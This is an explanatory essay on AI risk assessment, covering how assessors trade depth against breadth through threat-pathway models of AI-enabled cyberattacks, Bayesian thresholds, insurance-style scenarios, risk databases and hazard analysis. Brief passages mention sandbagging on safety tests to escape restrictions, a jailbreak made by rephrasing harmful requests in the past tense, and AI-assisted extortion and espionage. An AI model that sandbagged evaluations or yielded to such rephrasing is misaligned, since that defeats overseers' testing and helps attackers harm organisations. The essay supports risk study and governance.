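# Depth versus Breadth in AI Risk Assessment and Governance

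## What depth and breadth mean in AI risk assessment

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm AI systems could do, how likely it is and how bad it would be. AI companies assess their models before release, governments assess risks before they write rules, and outside researchers do some of the work for both. Nobody has the staff to study every risk closely, so assessors must decide how many kinds of risk to study (breadth) and how much detail to study each one in (depth).

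A government office with six analysts, one year and no prospect of more money has 72 months of working time for assessing AI risks. It might start with the 24 kinds of risk that 272 experts rated in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). These include familiar harms such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, but also AI-enabled weapons, extreme concentration of power, and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The office could give each of the 24 risks three months of work, or pick four and give each of them eighteen.

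The experts' ranking gives the office a top five, but it doesn't show that the office can safely ignore the other 19 risks. Assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, the chance was still above 5% for all 24. These numbers are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

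### Risks, hazards and threat pathways

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). General risk managers use a broader definition. *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), which adopts the international vocabulary ISO 31073 word for word, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. The AI Act's narrower definition is more useful for safety work.

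A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Risk managers also use the term "risk source" for anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with other things. This includes poor data and confusion about who has authority to decide.

An AI model's skill at writing malicious code is a risk source. AI companies often use tests of such skills as a stand-in for the risk itself, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that harm also depends on who uses the skill and how vulnerable the target is. A threat pathway is the causal sequence of steps from the risk source to the harm. For example, a criminal group gets a model to write code that the model's safeguards should have blocked, then breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital's backups turn out to be useless, and surgeons cancel a week of operations.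 The attack can fail at any of these steps, and somebody could add a safeguard at any of them.

### The stages of risk management

Assessment belongs to a larger activity, risk management. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide it into five stages, following the international standards:

- Planning fixes the scope (which systems, which uses, whose harm counts), the objectives, and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
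- Risk identification finds and lists what could go wrong. It covers the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the possible consequences.
- Risk analysis works out how likely and how severe each listed risk is.
- Risk evaluation compares those results with the criteria from the planning stage.
- Risk mitigation reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

Strictly speaking, "risk assessment" covers only identification, analysis and evaluation. Other schemes divide the process differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for example, merges analysis with evaluation, adds governance as a separate component, and presents the whole process as a cycle.

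The breadth of an assessment depends mostly on risk identification. If the office's analysts never list a risk, nobody will analyse it, and it will remain after mitigation. The ISO vocabulary notes that the risk left after treatment "can contain unidentified risk". To leave fewer gaps, assessors often start from a risk taxonomy, which is an ordered list of kinds of risk. AI researchers have published several. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that a taxonomy can also make a list of risks look more complete than it is.

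Depth mostly concerns the analysis stage, where an analyst can assign a risk one rough score or spend months studying a single pathway. Data on AI harms are scarce, so much of this work relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities. Saeri and colleagues used a version called the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Between identification and full analysis, an assessor may also screen many risks quickly to decide which deserve detailed study.

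I say "mostly" is the right word for both stages because the boundaries leak.

Planning limits breadth before anyone starts listing risks. A company that assesses only the bare model, for example, leaves out the products that other firms build on it. Many techniques also add breadth and depth at the same time. In a hazard and operability study, a method from safety engineering, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow. A single afternoon session can add risks to the list and supply much of the detail about them.

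### Coverage and granularity

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, treat breadth and depth as separate choices, although people often talk about them as two ends of one scale. Coverage (breadth) is the share of all relevant risks that an assessment considers at all. Granularity (depth) is how finely the assessment breaks one risk into steps and estimates. An assessor can set either one high or low regardless of the other, if the budget allows.

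Suppose, for example, that the office can pay for 48 careful estimates. Assessing a risk coarsely takes two estimates, one for probability and one for severity, while assessing it in detail takes twelve, spread along a pathway.

| | Coarse: 2 estimates per risk | Fine: 12 estimates per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: 24 risks | 48 | 288 |
| Narrow: 4 risks | 8 | 48 |

Arguments about depth and breadth usually compare a wide, coarse assessment with a narrow, fine one because the two cost the same. A wide, fine assessment would cost six times the budget. A narrow, coarse one would leave most of the budget unspent, and an office that does this has made a mistake rather than a trade-off.

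Real assessments fall in different parts of this table. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is wide and coarse. For each risk, experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, and the researchers acknowledge that two experts rating the same risk may have had different causal pathways in mind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is in the opposite corner. It selects particular pathways, breaks them into measurable steps and puts a number on each step, using AI-enabled cyberattacks as the worked example.

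AI companies' safety frameworks show that breadth and depth can vary independently. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies typically monitor between two and four areas of risk. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the evaluators suggested. OpenAI covered fewer but split the risk from AI autonomy into four parts that it tracks separately, including sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) also scores breadth and depth separately, because a government document can mention many risks without covering any of them in depth.

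Depth and breadth can sometimes increase together. Participants in *RiskLens* (2026), a study of a tool for AI risk evaluation, reported considering more categories of risk and relying more on evidence. These self-reports are weak evidence that the assessments improved, but they suggest that an inexperienced assessor may be able to improve both depth and breadth before having to trade one for the other. A good tool helps assessors do more in the same amount of time, though limited time still forces a trade-off eventually.

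Coverage is also harder to measure than the definition suggests, because nobody has a complete list of relevant risks to divide by. Four risks out of 24 is a sixth of one particular list, and each entry on that list includes many pathways. An office could work on cyberattacks for a whole year and still model only a few of the ways they happen. Jackson and colleagues note that coverage remains partial even in cybersecurity, where the taxonomies are relatively mature, so they suggest that many current methods yield a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safeguards but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

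A more detailed model also has more possible dependencies between its estimates, which are easy to overlook. Estimates may rise and fall together, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. A model with *n* estimates has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so five estimates have 10 pairs, ten have 45, and the twelve-estimate pathway in the table has 66. Analysts usually avoid this work by assuming that the estimates are independent, but Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption rarely justified.

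### Systemic, novel and combined risks

Much of the dispute over depth and breadth concerns risks that do not fit neatly on a list.

A systemic risk arises from, or spreads through, the connections between parts of society. The idea comes from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) applies it to AI with the example of a leading language model that has a systematic bias. Employers, lenders and content moderators all build on the model, so the same bias appears in all their decisions at once.

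The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly, as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the Act's own examples, which include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues use the general sense, in which systemic risks come from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

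A major accident that stems from a frontier model's unusual abilities can count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act even if interconnections played no part in causing it. The Act's definition can also exclude a small, older model embedded deep in a power grid, though such a model can be a systemic risk in the general sense. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for this exclusion.

A novel risk has no close precedent in past incidents or existing lists. Sandbagging, in which an AI model underperforms on a safety test, possibly to escape restrictions, was once a novel risk. An assessor working from a list of ordinary software failures would not have found it there, but researchers have since observed it in experiments. Sandbagging is now on the lists and is therefore no longer novel, and the same is true of any risk known well enough to be given as an example.

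A combined risk, which some writers call combinatorial, is a harm that several capabilities, systems or events produce together but none would produce alone. Suppose a dozen investment firms use trading models trained on similar data. Prices dip, every model sells, and the dip becomes a crash. No single firm's sale would have caused the crash, and an assessor who examined the models one by one might have passed them all. The crash would also be a systemic risk, so these labels overlap.

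### Why general-purpose AI makes the choice harder

Assessors in every field have limited time and money. These limits are a bigger problem for assessing general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Jackson and colleagues give three reasons.

The capabilities of a general-purpose AI model are open-ended. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant can specify most of the ways it might fail, because they know what the plant is for and what it consists of. Nobody can do this for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and plans journeys. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. As a result, a broad assessor can never finish listing the risks, and a narrow assessor has to choose a few without knowing what the list leaves out.

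The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. If the office spends eighteen months studying one pathway, the model at the start of that pathway may be obsolete before the report is out. A coarse survey becomes outdated just as fast but takes less work to repeat.

Finally, harm depends on people and setting. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. To catch such problems, an assessor has to study how people actually use the system, in detail and in many settings, which requires both more depth and more breadth.

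### Four positions

The office could reasonably get four kinds of advice. The first is to study a few threat pathways in detail, because only a step-by-step model shows where a safeguard would interrupt the pathway. The second is to cover as many kinds of risk as possible, because nobody designs a safeguard for a risk that nobody has listed. The third is a staged approach, broadly shared by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which screens widely and saves detailed study for the risks that the screening picks out. The fourth is to put much of the money into resilience, the ability of societies to absorb shocks, adapt and recover, because working backups help a hospital whatever brought its network down.

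Evidence can settle at least part of this disagreement. Relevant questions include whether detailed methods miss particular kinds of risk, and whether other fields regretted planning around a few scenarios. The case for breadth depends heavily on whether horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of new threats and opportunities, which are then sorted and ranked, finds risks while there is still time to act. The case for depth depends on whether detailed estimates are as reliable as their precision suggests. All four camps also make assumptions, often unstated, about whether attention to one risk must reduce attention to another.

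## The case for studying a few threat pathways in detail

People who favour depth would have the office spend its 72 months on four risks or fewer. Their first argument is that if a handful of risks account for most of the expected harm, a year spent halving one of them does more good than a year spent describing twenty minor ones. Nobody has shown that AI risks follow this pattern, and the survey by Saeri and colleagues gives it little support, since the experts saw a sizeable chance of catastrophe in 18 of the 24 risks. The other arguments for depth don't depend on this pattern.

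One reason to study only a few pathways is that experts are scarce. Judging how much an AI model would help a ransomware gang takes knowledge of both AI and cybercrime, and few people have both. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts to make such judgements, and nine took part. Each was asked for up to 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single type of attack, and could revise them in a second round. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. Nine experts spread over 24 risks would produce little more than first impressions.

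Safeguards and thresholds also need to target a specific mechanism. Engineers and regulators can't tell what to block or limit from a claim as broad as "AI makes cybercrime worse". The usual model is aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A manufacturer can show that it meets this limit only by working through how the aircraft could fail.

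Finally, a detailed claim has the advantage that it can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply damages by ten and the damage figures barely move, the modellers know they have a mistake to find. A prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. This check is hard in practice because AI capabilities and attack figures change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. But numerical models also allow smaller checks. Before sending one expert reviewer a list of twelve probabilities, the modellers falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. The reviewer objected to all three. A test with one reviewer and three planted errors proves little about accuracy, but nobody could have run it on a purely verbal assessment.

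### An attack chain in numbers

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack. To succeed, they have to get into a company's network (probability 0.5), then reach its important systems (0.4), then run their malware without setting off an alarm (0.2). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. A successful attack costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm per year is

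100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × $2 million = $8 million.

Now suppose a new AI model makes one or more of the steps easier.

| Change | Successful attacks a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | $8 million |
| First step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 4.8 | $9.6 million |
| Last step rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 8 | $16 million |
| Both | 9.6 | $19.2 million |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the harm changes in the same proportion as the probability of any one step. Doubling the last step's probability doubled the harm, and raising the first step's by a fifth raised the harm by a fifth. AI therefore has the most room to increase the harm at the hard steps. Perfect help with the first step would raise its probability from 0.5 to 1 and double the harm, while perfect help with the last step would multiply the harm by five.

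A defender can use the same arithmetic to decide where to spend money. Suppose AI has doubled the probability of the last step and expected harm is now $16 million a year. A better malware detector that returned that probability to 0.2 would save $8 million a year. A better email filter that cut the probability of the first step from 0.5 to 0.4 would save $3.2 million. If the two cost the same, the detector is the better buy. An AI company can similarly concentrate its testing and safeguards on the model's ability to disguise malware.

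Attackers often have more than one way in. If they can try both a deceptive email and a software flaw, and each works 30% of the time independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.51. A perfect defence against deceptive emails would then lower the chance of success at this first step only from 0.51 to 0.3. An analyst who had modelled the emails alone would have expected it to stop the attacks altogether.

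### Where the numbers come from

The hard part is finding numbers for the chain. Researchers often develop scenarios and estimates separately, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out, so detailed scenarios of AI disasters tend to lack probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for combining scenarios with estimates.

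The modellers start by choosing scenarios. They describe each possible cyberattack by its actor, target and method of attack, or vector. Existing lists of the three yield 560 combinations, far too many to study. The modellers favour combinations that have been common and drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets. They also look for attacks in which AI should make a difference, including some that were impossible without it.

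Next they break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They split the probability into steps. For cyberattacks they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another.

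How finely to split a pathway into steps is a matter of judgement. A narrow step is easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI skill. But every split assumes a particular route, and a real attacker may take a different one. An expert who answers the broader question "will they get in?" can allow for routes that nobody has listed. The method's rule of thumb is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, but to leave a step whole if there is data on how often it succeeds and none on how it is done.

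The third step is to estimate a baseline, meaning the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. The baseline for ransomware attacks on small businesses shows how much guesswork this involves. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from someone else. They assumed that 200 of these were organised groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups targeted small businesses, that 40% of those both encrypted and stole the victim's data, and that 29% got in through a software flaw. That left roughly ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. They estimated that each group made 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. These figures are all uncertain, but a critic who thinks one of the 40% figures should be 80% can change it and see how the total changes.

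To account for AI, the modellers need a measure of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on every new model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would give better evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues reviewed more than twenty benchmarks and kept two. These were Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws drawn from programmes that pay outsiders to report them.

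Experts then estimate the uplift, which is the change in each factor when attackers have AI. They consider a task that is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to complete the step. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve from benchmark score to risk. For each point, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. In this version of the Delphi method, experienced forecasters lead a group discussion before the experts revise their answers.

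To save effort, the cyber study skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. This is safe because the steps' success probabilities are multiplied together, so raising one from 0.85 to 1 can increase the total harm by at most 18%.

The last step combines the estimates. The modellers turn each expert's range for a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. Its height at a probability *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *a* and *b* control where the curve peaks and how wide it is. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 16, for example, the mean is 0.2 and most of the weight lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. Quantities such as damage have no natural upper limit, so for these the modellers use a stretched version of the same curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

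(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

With limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. It is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it.

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values together and records the result. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves the links between that person's estimates, since someone who expects AI to help with one step may well expect it to help with the others. The recorded results form a distribution of expected annual harm. This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average year but shows little about how bad the worst year could be, so *A Methodology for Quantitative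 AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues built nine models with this method. In the mildest scenario, an amateur gets into a small company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. Others cover stolen passwords, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of electricity networks. The most sophisticated is espionage by a leading state against a weapons manufacturer.

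They compared each baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, for which they used top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second level may now be the better guide.

With the AI of October 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in the invoice fraud model. It rose further with the stronger AI. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase in every model. AI brought in more attackers in some scenarios, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

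In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell. At least part of the fall comes from the method, so it does not show that AI protects large firms from ransomware. The nine human experts had time for only one model, ransomware against small businesses. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. According to its answers, the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Small reductions compound in a chain, so if four factors each fall by 10%, the total falls by 34%. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages further.

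Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the comparisons can help set priorities. One comparison measures how much each factor contributed to a rise in harm. Because the factors multiply, the natural measure of a factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the earlier example, AI multiplied the first step by 1.2 and the last by 2, so the total rose by a factor of 2.4. The last step's share is log 2 ÷ log 2.4, or 79%, and the first step's is 21%.

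The models can also help regulators decide where to set a threshold. For sabotage of a large electricity network, the simulated experts consistently wrote that the AI of October 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They wrote that AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could, and that attacks would then succeed more often. If this is right, a regulator worried about power cuts should track that skill specifically. A general score for "cyber capability" could rise for months without any improvement in that skill, or fail to show when AI had acquired it.

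### Bayesian networks and the problem of gradual change

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that AI companies have already set for cyber risk, many of which describe extreme new abilities. OpenAI's "critical" level, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The coding company Magic set one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding such flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

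Thresholds like these may miss a slow change in ordinary attacks. Suppose AI improves everything in the earlier attack chain a little. Criminals make 150 attempts instead of 100, the probability of the first step rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and that of the last rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Expected harm rises from $8 million to $18 million, which is more than when only the last step doubles in the table. No single change looks dramatic, and the AI model behind them might not cross any threshold that describes an extreme ability.

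Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when they are getting close, and to draw on evidence about attackers and consequences as well as AI capabilities. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. When someone adds evidence about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

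A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model substantially improves phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. If it does, 30% of phishing campaigns will succeed, and if it doesn't, 10% will. The expected success rate is (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 14%. Testers then try to get convincing phishing messages out of the model, and they manage it. Such a result has a 70% chance of occurring if the model really is a substantial help and a 10% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model helps becomes

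(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 64%,

and the expected success rate rises to about 23%. A regulator whose threshold was 20% would now have to act. Next month's incident reports could push the figure up or down again.

Jackson and colleagues also chose phishing as their case study. It is one of the most common attacks, and AI affects it in several modest ways, through more realistic text, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume. AI also improves the defences, which an assessment of attackers' capabilities alone would miss. Jackson and colleagues show how to break a general worry into variables that can be measured over time, though they don't propose a definitive threshold for phishing.

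Jackson and colleagues' method differs less from the scenario-based method than the names suggest, because Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network for their calculations. In their simpler network, each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score. This works well for estimating how likely the whole attack is to succeed, but it can't answer other questions, such as how likely one step is given that another has worked. Murray and colleagues start from a chosen attack and end with a sum of money, while Jackson and colleagues start from the decision about a threshold and try to use every relevant kind of evidence to inform it.

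The more general approach also requires more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten such causes needs 1,024. The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues lists this among the main limits of Bayesian networks, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts. An office with six analysts would have to keep its network small.

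### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Both methods are weakest on rare and enormous losses, because there is hardly any history of them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose borrowing a solution from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. As part of that programme, the Treasury now publishes one detailed attack scenario a year and asks insurers what it would cost them. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of them respond.

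In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash coordinates, the types of building affected and how soon the cloud service recovers (within 168 hours). Insurers add up the property damage, business losses and disability claims, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, modelled losses totalled more than $240 billion.

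Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to run the same exercise for severe AI scenarios. It would be cheap, since the terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. It would also involve people who estimate losses for a living, whose skills are usually missing from war games. They expect that putting a price on a scenario would calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

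The exercise would supply the last number in the attack chain, the damage from a successful attack, but not the probabilities. An event that would cause a $240 billion loss has an expected loss of $24 billion a year if its annual chance of happening is one in ten, but only $24,000 a year if the chance is one in ten million. The proposal therefore complements the scenario-based method but can't replace it.

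Scale is the obvious difficulty, because an AI catastrophe might be global and one failure might set off others, whereas the terrorism scenarios are local and specific. Carpenter and colleagues accept this but argue that much of the work would still carry over, because a massive cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI was involved. They add that in 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

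Insurers' present reluctance to cover AI is a less serious problem than it looks, because an insurer can estimate a loss without offering to pay for it. Anthropic disclosed when it filed to go public that insurers may lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm from AI (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build a working market for AI insurance.

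### Are the chosen pathways the ones that matter?

Critics object that analysts choose pathways because they are famous or easy to measure, and then mistake them for the most important ones. The cyber models partly support this objection. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges a bias towards attacks that have been common in the past. The models measure harm only in dollars, although a cyberattack on a hospital can kill people. The invoice fraud, where AI added the most risk, depends on deceiving people, a skill that neither benchmark tests directly, so the simulated experts had to infer it from hacking puzzles and software flaws.

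Defenders of the method reply that novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months, the period the models cover. Events in 2025 partly support this. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent that year to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. That was a big change in less than a year, but the steps were familiar, such as finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and copying data out. A model built from those steps would still have applied, although its figures for attackers and attempts would have needed rapid revision.

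The reply works less well for threats whose steps nobody has seen before, and Murray and colleagues say these need a different approach. The bias is called the Lucretius problem, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) define in *Dark Speculation* as the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios instead of waiting for examples. The insurance exercise would make this a yearly routine, and it could include scenarios that have no precedent or benchmark. But officials would still pick only one scenario a year, and they might well pick whatever had frightened them most recently.

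## The case for covering many risks

Adding up the harm from a few chosen pathways leaves out the harm from all the others. For this reason, people who favour breadth would rather the office had a rough figure for each of 24 risks than a careful figure for four.

An estimate that covers only some pathways to harm can show that an AI model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Suppose the office models four pathways in detail and gets expected harms of $20 million, $16 million, $9 million and $5 million a year, or $50 million altogether. The government plans to restrict any AI model that adds more than $100 million a year in expected harm. The office can't conclude that this model is under the limit, because the pathways it left out could add another $10 million or another $10 billion. If the four had come to $120 million, the office could have stopped there, since further pathways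 would only raise the total.

The partial total is a lower bound only if its estimates are right, no harm is counted twice, and the missing pathways add harm rather than reduce it. In two of the nine cyberattack models, AI appeared to reduce expected harm, though at least part of that reduction came from the method. If AI does reduce harm along many unmodelled pathways, the partial total could overstate the harm it adds.

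Jackson and colleagues point out in their account of the workshop that a regulator who wants to set a threshold or declare a system safe needs an upper bound or a worst case. They add that nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. The problem is worst for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there are no past cases to check the set against.

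A lower bound leaves out some pathways, so it can mislead even when used only to compare safeguards. In the earlier attack chain, the malware detector looked like a better choice than the email filter. But an email filter might also stop romance scams and fake invoices, which that model left out. The comparison is fair only if both safeguards act mainly on the pathways in the model. Otherwise it favours the specialised safeguard over the general one.

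### A database of published risks

The simplest way to lengthen a list of risks is to combine other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, then followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of them, using machine learning to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

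The researchers copied the risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* describes an early version with over 700 entries. The database had over 1,600 by December 2025, according to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and the March 2026 version has 1,725.

Slattery and colleagues sort the entries by cause and by type of harm. They classify causes by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. They group types of harm into seven domains, split into 24 subdomains. Saeri and colleagues later asked their experts to rate these 24 risks.

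The average list in the database covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual lists cover between 1 and 20. More than three quarters of the lists include something on the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7% include multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. If an analyst picked ten of these lists at random, there would be about a 48% chance that none of them mentioned multi-agent risks (0.93<sup>10</sup> = 0.48). The office would therefore do better to start from the combined database than from the lists its analysts already know.

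The database's 1,725 entries should not be counted as separate risks, because some are broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and others are particular cases within those categories. Sources also use the same word for different problems, such as "privacy" for both a model leaking its training data and a government spying on its citizens. About 13% of the entries were too vague to sort by type of harm or did not describe a risk.

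The selection rules also leave gaps. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single sector or a single kind of risk, and anything not in English. They also recorded no likelihoods, severities or interactions between risks, so an analyst can't use the database to work out which risks might combine. A new risk can enter the database only after someone has published a description of it.

### Searching a system for hazards

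Assessors need a way to come up with possible hazards that nobody has published. For example, a clinic might use an AI assistant to read patients' messages, answer routine questions and pass urgent messages to a nurse.

One way is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a guideword method that engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. The team starts by writing down what each part of the process should do. For example, the assistant might be expected to pass every urgent message to the nurse within five minutes.

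| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The assistant does not pass on an urgent message | Nobody treats the patient |
| More | It marks most messages as urgent | The nurse starts to skim them |
| As well as | It adds a symptom the patient never mentioned | The nurse treats the wrong problem |
| Part of | It leaves out the patient's other medicines | The nurse suggests a drug that reacts with them |
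| Reverse | It tells an urgent patient to wait | The patient stays at home |
| Late | The message arrives after the nurse's shift | Nobody reads it until morning |

Applying seven guidewords to each part of a ten-part process gives 70 prompts, which take about six hours at five minutes each. The guidewords force the team to consider failures that nobody would have raised otherwise, such as marking too many messages as urgent.

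HAZOP depends on a clear statement of what the system should do. The clinic can write one for its assistant, but the company that built the underlying model can't write one for every use its customers will find. Teams also usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss a risk that arises when several occur together.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to deal with accidents in which every component works as its designers intended. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was dangerous, took it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or stopped too soon. Then they look for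 reasons a controller might do any of these things.

The clinic's manager sets the nurses' hours and gets a weekly report on the average time patients wait for a reply. The assistant answers most messages within seconds, so the average looks excellent and the manager cuts the nurses' hours. Urgent messages now wait longer. The assistant has made no mistake and the report is accurate, so a list of the assistant's possible errors would not include this hazard. The analysts find it by asking what the manager knows. To do this, they have to understand the whole clinic, and they will still miss hazards from people or organisations outside their diagram.

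Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system itself. They object that assessors often test a selection of familiar hazards without recording the assumptions behind the choice. Their alternative, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, works through a taxonomy with four main branches:

- capabilities, such as writing persuasively
- domain knowledge, such as knowing how drugs interact
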